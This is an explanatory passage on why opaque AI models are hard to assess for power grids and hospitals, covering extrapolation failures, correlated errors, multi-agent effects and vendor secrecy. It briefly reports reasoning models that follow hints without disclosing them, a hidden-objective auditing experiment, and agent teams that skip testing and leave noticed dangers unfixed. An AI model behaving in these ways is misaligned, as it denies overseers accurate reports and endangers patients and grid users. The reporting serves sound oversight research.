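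A grid model could have the same ambiguity. If cold weather and high demand nearly always coincide in the operator's records, the model might have learned to respond to either, and nobody would notice until the two separated, such as on a cold public holiday when demand is lower. Li and colleagues knew the possible rules in advance and had hundreds of models to compare, but an operator with one licensed model has neither advantage.

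In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which individual answers from a language model would be wrong. Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, they first located the internal activity that carried a key step of a task, such as whether a price was above a given minimum. For each new question, they copied this activity into the model while it processed questions it had already answered correctly. If the output changed as the known method for solving the task required, they predicted that the answer to the new question was right.

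This method was the best predictor in eight of ten tests with altered questions. In one test, replacing dollar signs with lira signs cut the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The method scored 0.856 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own confidence scored 0.631, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method ranked them in the wrong order about one time in seven.

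That helps in deciding which outputs a person should check, but it has two limits for a grid operator. First, the method worked best where researchers already understood how the model solved the task, and its advantage was small on a general knowledge exam where they did not. Second, Huang and colleagues changed only details that should not have affected the answer, such as spelling, language or the currency symbol. A severe cold spell may change the correct answer, because power stations and customers behave differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for interpretability.

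### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. An operator can read these steps without special tools or access. CISA and its partners advise operators to request that AI outputs include "clear and transparent documentation of decision-making processes", so that people can understand and validate the outputs. However, a model generates its stated reasoning in the same way as its answer, and this process does not guarantee that the reasoning describes what determined the answer.

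Researchers often measure how far a model's explanations differ from its actual reasoning by asking it the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently made the difference, and an accurate explanation should mention it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the reasoning models it tested often followed such hints without mentioning them. Newer models may do better or worse, and results from quiz questions are weak evidence about grid operations. An operator could adapt the test by changing the wind forecast in a request and checking whether the explanation changes along with the recommendation.

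Researchers are also starting to compare a model's stated reasoning with its internal activity. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each written step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* applies circuit tracing to selected parts of the reasoning. These checks could catch some false accounts, but they need access to the model's weights and depend on the same approximations as the graphs. Even an accurate account covers only one answer, and the model might reason differently the next time it gets the same question.

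CISA's guidance is more cautious elsewhere. It says it is an open question whether explainability techniques are adequate for operational technology, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It also recommends logging inputs, outputs and timestamps. An auditor can compare such a log with other records and use it to rerun a decision, whereas a written explanation is another output that somebody has to check. The hypothetical reserve network doesn't write explanations. If the vendor added a language model to write them, that model might have no access to the network's workings.

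### Would a readable model be better?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some inputs, and users generally can't tell which. She also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or temperature. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and criminal record to predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

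A readable model for setting power reserves might add up 20 separate curves, one for each input. An engineer could look at the temperature curve below −10°C, see that it goes flat because the records contain few colder days, and correct it before winter. The curves would also show the smallest reserve the model can recommend. If their lowest points plus the model's fixed starting value add up to 700 megawatts, the model can never recommend less than that. The engineer would still have to judge whether 700 megawatts is enough.

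Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite side in the same year, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories of disease have often led them to useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that careful testing for a particular use can matter more than an explanation, and that demanding explanations may leave patients with less accurate systems. Wood and Rebera add that people with good judgement and minimal knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly. But they acknowledge that opacity may keep users from knowing what mistakes the system could make, and therefore from setting suitable limits on its use.

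Much of this disagreement depends on whether adequate testing is possible. London's argument is strong when it is. PG&E can send crews to thousands of flagged transformers and count the false alarms, so it has less need to know how the model chose them. A drug trial can likewise enrol thousands of patients with the disease. But a grid operator can't test its reserve model on thousands of severe cold spells, when the model could do the most harm. When testing is this limited, Rudin's position seems the better default, unless readable models turn out to be much less accurate.

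The evidence that explainability doesn't reduce accuracy is encouraging but thin. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) reviewed 35 papers on detecting, diagnosing and predicting faults in industrial equipment, which is close to what many utilities use AI for. Most of the papers used real industrial data, and readable models were among the most common approaches. None of the papers reported poor performance, so the reviewers concluded that explainability had not reduced accuracy. But a single reviewer graded the results largely from what each paper said about its own method, and researchers seldom publish methods that perform badly. The review also mixed readable models with explanations added to opaque ones. It shows that explainable systems can perform well on this kind of data, but not how much better an opaque model might have done.

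Bilodeau and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence that a readable model might often do nearly as well as an opaque one on tabular data. They suspect that simple attribution methods worked better on tables than on images because the networks had learned fairly simple functions from the tables. Sensor readings that change over time could be harder, because the useful pattern may lie in a long sequence of values rather than in any single value.

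An operator could ask the vendor to train a readable model on the same data as the opaque one and compare the two, looking separately at past storms and cold spells. If the opaque model saved 1% of reserve costs in ordinary weather but did no better in storms, the operator could weigh that saving against the risk of behaviour it can't foresee. If the opaque model did much better in storms, that would be a good reason to use it, although results from only a few storms would be weak evidence.

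### What an assessor can do with an explanation

An explanation can justify rejecting a model much more easily than accepting one. Suppose attribution suggests that the reserve model relies heavily on a weather station that is about to close. An engineer can change that station's readings, run the model again and see whether the recommendation becomes dangerously low. If it does, the engineer has found a fault, whether or not the attribution was reliable. Interpretability tools have helped in this way with language models too, including in an experiment where auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden. But if the tools turn up nothing suspicious, the model may be sound or the tools may have missed a problem.

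In principle, a favourable inspection could also shorten testing by raising an assessor's prior confidence. But to justify that confidence, someone would have to extensively test many models that had passed the same inspection and see how often they met the target. Li and colleagues could check their predictions because each test took a fraction of a second and the right answer was always clear.

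No attribution score, feature or written explanation described here limits what an opaque model can do on an input nobody has tried. For that, an assessor needs a model simple enough to read, a separate safeguard that restricts the model's outputs, or a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range (formal verification).

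## Why does good performance in normal conditions say little about a crisis?

Untested inputs are most likely to appear during a crisis. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. Some shift is always under way, and a model may tolerate much of it, but a crisis can bring a large shift within hours.

### What changes in a crisis

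Suppose the hypothetical grid operator's records go down to −12°C and a cold spell reaches −20°C. The reserve model has to extrapolate, or produce an output for conditions outside its data. Its recommendation depends largely on the type of model. If the other inputs stay the same, boosted trees like those NESO commissioned give the same output at −20°C as at −12°C, because no decision in the trees distinguishes between the two temperatures. Many neural networks instead continue in roughly a straight line, with whatever slope training left at the edge of the data. If power stations start to freeze and the need for reserve climbs steeply, both types of model could recommend far too little, even though both fitted the records well.

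An input can also stay within its usual range while its relationship to the outcome changes. During the COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020, the weather was ordinary but offices and factories had closed. Forecasting models that had learned how much electricity people use on a mild Tuesday tended to predict too much demand until engineers corrected or retrained them.

Many US hospitals use a model from the records company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers have questioned its accuracy even in ordinary conditions. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that its daily alerts rose across a group of US hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts were probably right, since hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But COVID-19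 can also cause fever and fast breathing, which a model trained before the pandemic could easily misclassify as sepsis.

Sensors often fail in the conditions that make their readings most valuable. Ice can jam the spinning cups that measure wind speed, so the instrument reads zero in a gale. Software commonly replaces a missing reading with the last good value or a seasonal average. This works well for a single fault on an ordinary day, but in a severe cold spell the seasonal average temperature is far too warm, and using it makes the model's input look normal. A test on cleaned-up historical data would probably contain few such faults.

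A model's recommendations can also change the data it later receives, which engineers call feedback. For example, if a model recommends a high reserve on a cold evening, the operator may pay factories to use less power. Demand then falls below the forecast, and a model retrained on these records may learn that cold evenings need less reserve. In the next cold spell, the factories may have nothing left to cut. Sepsis alerts carry the same risk. If a doctor treats a patient early and sepsis never develops, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

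### How many stressed cases does a year contain?

Suppose stress conditions make up 0.1% of the year, or just under nine hours. About 105 of the reserve model's 105,120 annual recommendations fall in those hours. If all 105 are sound, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3/105, or about 2.9%, on the error rate under stress. If every recommendation that year were sound, the bound on the overall error rate would be about 1 in 35,000, which is 1,000 times tighter.

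A model that failed in 2% of stressed cases and never otherwise would make about two dangerous errors a year, or one in 50,000 recommendations. It would easily meet an overall target of one error in 10,000 recommendations.

Even the 2.9% bound is too low, because stressed hours come in clusters. If the nine hours came from three winter evenings, and the model tended to get a whole evening right or wrong, the operator would have seen closer to three independent cases than 105. The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for numbers this small, but the formula behind it, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, gives a bound of *p* ≈ 63% when *n* is 3. A model that failed on half of all such evenings would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

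To show that the error rate under stress is below 1 in 1,000, the operator would need 3,000 independent stressed cases without an error. Collecting them would take 29 years if all 105 stressed cases a year were independent, and 1,000 years if only three were.

### Can AI forecast weather it has never seen?

Weather forecasting offers far more evidence about extremes than a single grid does, because researchers can use records from the whole planet. Grid operators also depend on weather forecasts.

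*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested extrapolation by training 25 copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. Five copies received all the data. For another five, the researchers removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data overall. Five more copies lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether a smaller training set could by itself explain any difference. The last ten were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

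The researchers then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The copies trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well, but those trained without any predicted much weaker storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the copies with full data fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the copies without strong cyclones stayed above 980. When the researchers started these copies from a moment when a cyclone was already stronger than any in their training data, the copies predicted that it would weaken.

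The copies trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on ordinary global weather and on weak cyclones. An assessor who had only those scores could not have told which copies would fail on strong cyclones. The failing forecasts also gave no sign of trouble, because each described a plausible moderate storm.

Checking each input separately against the training data would not have caught the problem either, because pressures below 988 hectopascals were common there. But they occurred only in storms outside the tropics, which form and behave differently. Similarly, a grid model's training data might include calm evenings, very cold evenings and evenings with several power stations down for repair, but none with all three conditions.

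FourCastNet forecasts six hours at a time and uses each forecast as the input for the next, so a bias towards familiar conditions can build up. *WIND* (2026) describes a similar effect over longer periods, in which AI weather models that start from a warmer climate drift back towards the climate in their training data.

FourCastNet is now an old model, and Sun and colleagues examined only one kind of extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the leading European physics-based model, which calculates the weather from equations for how the atmosphere moves. The study divided the world's land into small cells and found every case in 2020 where a cell was hotter, colder or windier than in the same month of any year from 1979 to 2017. There were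 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could account for many of the heat records.

The AI models mostly beat the physics-based model on average weather but did worse on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast length. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather passed the old record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

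Newer models have since done much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the earlier comparison was unfair. The three AI models each gave a single forecast, and their training rewarded them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or a record 42°C. The training rewards a forecast of 39°C, which is three degrees too low if the record is broken. The physics-based model simulates one possible future, which might reach 42°C. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, not the outcome, broke the record. The physics-based model still did better.

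Forecasters can avoid the problem by running an ensemble of perhaps 50 forecasts that covers the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared how well two AI ensembles and the European physics-based ensemble forecast heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was only 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still scored better on extremes overall.

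The advantage was smaller when the researchers checked the forecasts against thermometers at weather stations instead of a gridded reconstruction of the weather. In the station check, the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. This may be partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out local peaks. Even so, a utility that used the highest member of the better ensemble as its worst case would have underestimated about half of the station records.

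Strong winds remain harder for AI models than heat. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather that broke local records by increasing margins. As the margin increased, their advantage over the physics-based ensemble shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme heat records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones. The best AI model predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025, but it tended to underestimate peak wind. That error matters for reserve power because wind turbines shut down in very strong winds to prevent damage. A forecast slightly below the cut-off speed could miss the sudden loss of a whole wind farm.

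These successes don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A record for London may be an ordinary summer day in Madrid, so a model trained on global data has examples of similar heat from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found the same kind of transfer. The copies trained without strong cyclones from one ocean could still forecast some of that ocean's Category 5 storms, apparently by learning from the other ocean. Only the copies trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed completely. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out problems beyond the training data.

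An operator should therefore ask whether the training data contains anything like the crisis it fears. A reserve model trained only on data from one mild region has no example of a severe freeze, while a model also trained on data from colder grids might cope with one. But power stations in colder regions often have better protection against frost, so the same temperature could cause fewer failures there. Someone would still have to test whether the model's predictions are accurate for the mild region.

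### When many operators share a model

Twenty operators using the same reserve model would make about 2,100 recommendations a year under stress. If the operators were neighbours, the same three storms might account for all of these cases, so pooling their records would hardly improve the evidence, even though a record without errors would seem to lower the upper bound on the error rate under stress from 2.9% to 0.14%.

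The same dependence makes a failure more harmful. Suppose 20 neighbouring operators can cope with a storm if no more than two of them run short of power, because the rest can send them some. The table compares 20 models that err independently with 20 copies of one model that receive the same inputs and therefore always err together.

| Chance that any one model errs in a storm | Chance that three or more err, if independent | Chance that three or more err, if identical |
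|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 890,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Making each model ten times more reliable reduces the risk of a regional shortage almost 900-fold if the models fail independently, but only tenfold if they are identical. Real operators would fall between these two cases because their local inputs differ.

Buying from different vendors gives less protection if they rely on the same data, software or suppliers. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the best AI weather models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for the starting conditions of each forecast. A fault in those conditions could therefore affect several competing products at once. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes similar dependencies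 on software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. An attacker who compromised one of these could reach many otherwise unconnected organisations.

Researchers have measured some of this overlap. The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from different developers but tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models in 2025 and reported that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models they tested are now dated, and agreement on test questions is only indirect evidence about infrastructure. Still, an operator that uses one language model to check another should measure how often they fail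 together.

### When many copies act at once

Many copies of a model can cause trouble even if none of them makes an error. Suppose a home battery draws 5 kilowatts when it charges, and its controller starts charging whenever the price of electricity falls below a set level. In a test of one copy, this saves the owner money and has no noticeable effect on the grid. A thousand copies would add 5 megawatts of demand in the same minute, and a million would add 5,000 megawatts, several times the output of a large power station. The test of one copy could not reveal this because everyone else's behaviour stayed the same.

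Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, produced a small version of this problem with language-model agents. Each agent had one job to complete and chose between two simulated servers. In the main test, nine jobs remained, with time for one more attempt. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as out of service, but the researchers also showed every agent a correct record of a recent success there. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

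min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Nine agents choosing between two servers, A and B, would complete eight jobs if seven chose A and two chose B. In four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A, which completed about six jobs and left B idle. Each agent had used accurate evidence sensibly, so an assessor who watched only one of them would have seen nothing wrong. Yet if the other eight all chose A, the ninth would have a two-in-three chance of success there and would be certain to succeed at B. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, too many agents chose B, the smaller server, and the group completed only 4.9 jobs on average.

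Because the agents received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, they could coordinate only by chance. If each chose A independently with probability *p*, the best possible average would be 7.4 jobs, at *p* ≈ 0.74. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 6.0 to 7.4 jobs and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4, but made little difference to two of the other models. When all the agents got the same number, Sol averaged 5.1 jobs, fewer than the 6.0 it averaged with no number, so the benefit came from giving agents different numbers.

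In another test, both servers worked throughout, and agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. This feedback made them crowd one server and then the other. All 16 chose A, the ten it turned away all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The agents finished sooner when they couldn't see the counts. The problem is older than language models. *Adaptive Load Balancing*, from 1995, describes much simpler learning programs that shared their data and then overloaded whichever resource looked least busy.

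Crowding did no harm when there was spare capacity. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of waiting jobs from nine to six, the two models they tested lost nothing, because server A could handle every job alone. A group of identical agents might therefore perform perfectly for years and waste capacity only when it ran short. Twenty grid operators could have the same problem if their models all planned to import power from the one neighbour with a surplus.

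Agents that can talk to each other don't necessarily do better than a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team running the same model achieved 30% when its agents could exchange messages and 7% when they could not.

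Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. A successful trial with four agents would therefore have been a poor guide to how 16 would behave, let alone 1,000.

The teams in that study served users with competing needs, but agents with a common goal can also behave less safely together than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) reported this across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) then looked for the cause. In one task, agents used synthetic records to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose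 how far to favour safety. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. An assessor could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or from how a team using the same model behaved on another task.

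Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger they had noticed if it lay outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of the gap in the news task. The study covered only Claude models and forced a conflict between safety and cost, so its figures are weak evidence of how often real teams would fail.

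Srinivasan and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and give every agent a written safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In *Worse Together*, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents booking urgent clinic appointments raised its success rate from 71% to 95% after the researchers gave every agent firmer booking instructions. A single agent succeeded 84% of the time, but it had not received the same instructions.

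These remedies only work if someone can instruct the whole group. A company that runs its own team of agents can do that, and can test the team at the size it plans to use. The hypothetical grid operator cannot, because its copy of the reserve model interacts with copies that belong to other operators. It may not know who those operators are, since only the vendor has the full list of customers.

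## What do vendors keep secret, and why?

A vendor may keep more than its customer list secret. The table pairs each thing the vendor of the hypothetical reserve model might withhold with a question the grid operator could not answer without it.

| What the vendor withholds | What the operator cannot find out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Which small changes to the inputs would make the recommendation dangerously low? |
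| Training data | Do the examples include a freeze as severe as −20°C? |
| Architecture (the model's type and internal layout) | On a day colder than any in the records, will the output stay flat or keep rising? |
| Test results | How often was the model wrong in storms, as opposed to over a whole year? |
| Known failures | When should staff ignore the recommendation? |
| Update dates | Does last winter's record describe the model now running? |
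| Upstream suppliers | Could one fault make a rival vendor's model fail on the same day? |

An operator can fill some of these gaps itself. If it sends the model the same 100 test cases every morning, a change in the answers probably means the vendor has updated something. But test cases are a poor way to find out whether two vendors bought their weather data from the same supplier.

### How vendors keep a model secret

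Vendors rely heavily on trade secret law. In the US and the EU, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights, training data and test results can qualify. The protection has no fixed term, but it ends if the information becomes public, so vendors have good reason to be wary of disclosure. A vendor can still share test results without losing protection if the customer or regulator receiving them agrees to keep them confidential.

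Trade secret law also generally allows a buyer to take a product apart to learn how it works, but licences often ban such reverse engineering. Some also forbid customers to run performance tests or publish the results without the vendor's consent. Software engineers call a ban on publishing a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt. His unflattering tests of database software in the early 1980s prompted Oracle to add one to its licence. Such a clause might prevent a utility from telling neighbouring utilities how badly its reserve model performed in storms. Courts do not always uphold these terms. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software maker Network Associates from telling customers that they needed its permission to publish reviews.

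Hosting adds a practical barrier to the legal ones. Because the vendor hosts the reserve model, the operator has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but has no model file to examine. The vendor can also limit how many test cases the operator sends, and can replace the model without the operator installing anything.

### Epic's sepsis model

A vendor's secrecy can hide serious weaknesses even in a simple model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression. This type of model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. Like COMPAS, Epic's model was opaque mainly because its maker kept it secret.

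Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic gave the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

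Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an outside check. The study used records from 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

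At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught 843 cases, including only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time. Alerts were most likely to help these 183 patients.

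In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well by recognising what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. A hospital that knew only Epic's AUC could not tell how much it depended on these choices.

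A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients supported this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model appeared accurate when the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected the condition.

Outside researchers have since checked several of Epic's models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first sepsis model and obtained an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic had also reported better results for its hospital readmission and end-of-life care models than outside researchers found. But Epic's figure of 0.80 for its model of patients' general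 deterioration was almost identical to the outside figure of 0.79. A vendor's unverified figure may well be right, but a hospital cannot tell whether it is without repeating the work.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from boosted trees, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. It also uses a current international definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

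The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which agrees with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured. The researchers got Epic's figures in a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct. This required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

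The improvement was real but reached hospitals slowly. The first widely noticed outside check came three years after the model's release, and the multicentre check of the second version came four years after its release. In August 2025 Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

These studies compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. A tester with good records can do this with black-box access, without the model's weights. The Michigan hospitals supplied 2,552 sepsis cases in less than a year, but a grid operator testing a model the same way on severe winter evenings might have only three cases.

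US health regulators required more disclosure for a time. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a rule that took effect in January 2025 and required certified health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool. These included the training data, known risks, how the developer had validated the tool and how well it performed. With such facts, a hospital could have questioned Epic's definition of sepsis before running its own study.

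The same regulator removed this requirement in October 2026, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The change takes effect by 1 January 2027. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), argues that lighter certification requirements will reduce the burden on developers and increase competition, which would give hospitals more choice. Competition would help most if hospitals could compare the products' accuracy, but they will now have to get the information to do so through contracts or their own tests.

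### How much do other vendors disclose?

Evidence from other infrastructure is thinner. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. Several described vendors switching on AI features in products their organisations had already approved. One said an upgrade notice might mention AI only "in small text". Another complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and offer "no transparency of what model it is at any time". Others were less worried and trusted large suppliers to protect their own reputations.

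The interviews mostly concerned chatbots and office software, and the participants reported no use of unapproved AI in safety-critical work. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how vendors treat customers than of the dangers of any control system. Still, an operator that does not know when its office software gains an AI feature may also have trouble noticing when a control room product gains one.

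Thapa and colleagues drew on 226 sources for their review and found that vendor opacity was a recurring obstacle in the literature. Researchers often design safety checks on the assumption that someone can inspect the data, the model and the software it depends on. But operators frequently have a component that the vendor controls, and they have limited information about where its parts came from. The review does not measure how many operators have this problem.

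Scores for disclosure exist mainly for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers out of 100 on the information they disclose. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote six more. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell its models.

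The index measures openness, not safety, so IBM's score does not show that its models are more reliable. A low score still matters to infrastructure operators, because a vendor that builds a product on another company's model cannot pass on facts that company withholds. Even with excellent contract terms, an operator might not learn what data the underlying model was trained on.

### The case for secrecy

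Some of what vendors hide is worth protecting. Gathering data and training a model can be expensive, and a competitor who obtained the weights could run the same model for little more than the cost of the computers. If vendors could not prevent this, fewer might invest in small markets such as grid control.

Secrecy can also hinder attackers. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to the inputs would cause the largest error, then try to introduce them through a hacked sensor. One who sees only the outputs usually needs much more trial and error. Disclosure can also put privacy at risk, because some models can reproduce parts of their training data, which for a hospital model could include patients' details. Thapa and colleagues warn that a language model could expose descriptions of a network's layout, or even login details, if these entered its training data.

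A competitor may not need the weights to copy a model. In distillation, a developer sends a model many inputs, collects the outputs and trains a second model to imitate them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models this way on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but many developers' terms forbid customers from using it to build a competing product.

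The threat of distillation gives vendors a reason to limit queries as well as hide weights, which makes honest testing harder. Checking how the reserve model responds to small changes in its inputs takes thousands of runs, and the vendor might mistake these for an attempt to copy the model. An operator planning such a test would need permission in advance.

### The case against relying on it

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on hiding a design. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the machinery, as long as the key stayed secret. Modern cryptographers follow his advice by publishing their ciphers and inviting others to break them, so that friendly experts can find flaws before enemies do.

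The principle applies only partly to AI models. A cipher has a short key that its users can replace in seconds if it leaks. A model has no equivalent, because an attacker would study the weights themselves, and replacing them means retraining the model and repeating its tests. This is a fair argument against publishing the weights of a model that controls physical equipment.

But secrecy is weak protection on its own. An insider may leak the weights, or a hacker may steal them. An attacker can also build an imitation from the original's outputs and study it for inputs that fool both. Thapa and colleagues list this among the risks to infrastructure. A vendor therefore still has to make the model and the surrounding system hard to exploit, and outside testers could help.

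The arguments for secrecy justify keeping weights and raw patient records from the public, but they hardly justify hiding the date of an update or the fact that the coldest day in the training data was −12°C. A competitor would gain little from either fact, but an operator could plan around both. Deciding whether to disclose known failures is harder, since an attacker might exploit one before the vendor fixes it. Software companies commonly deal with this by warning affected customers privately and publishing the details later.

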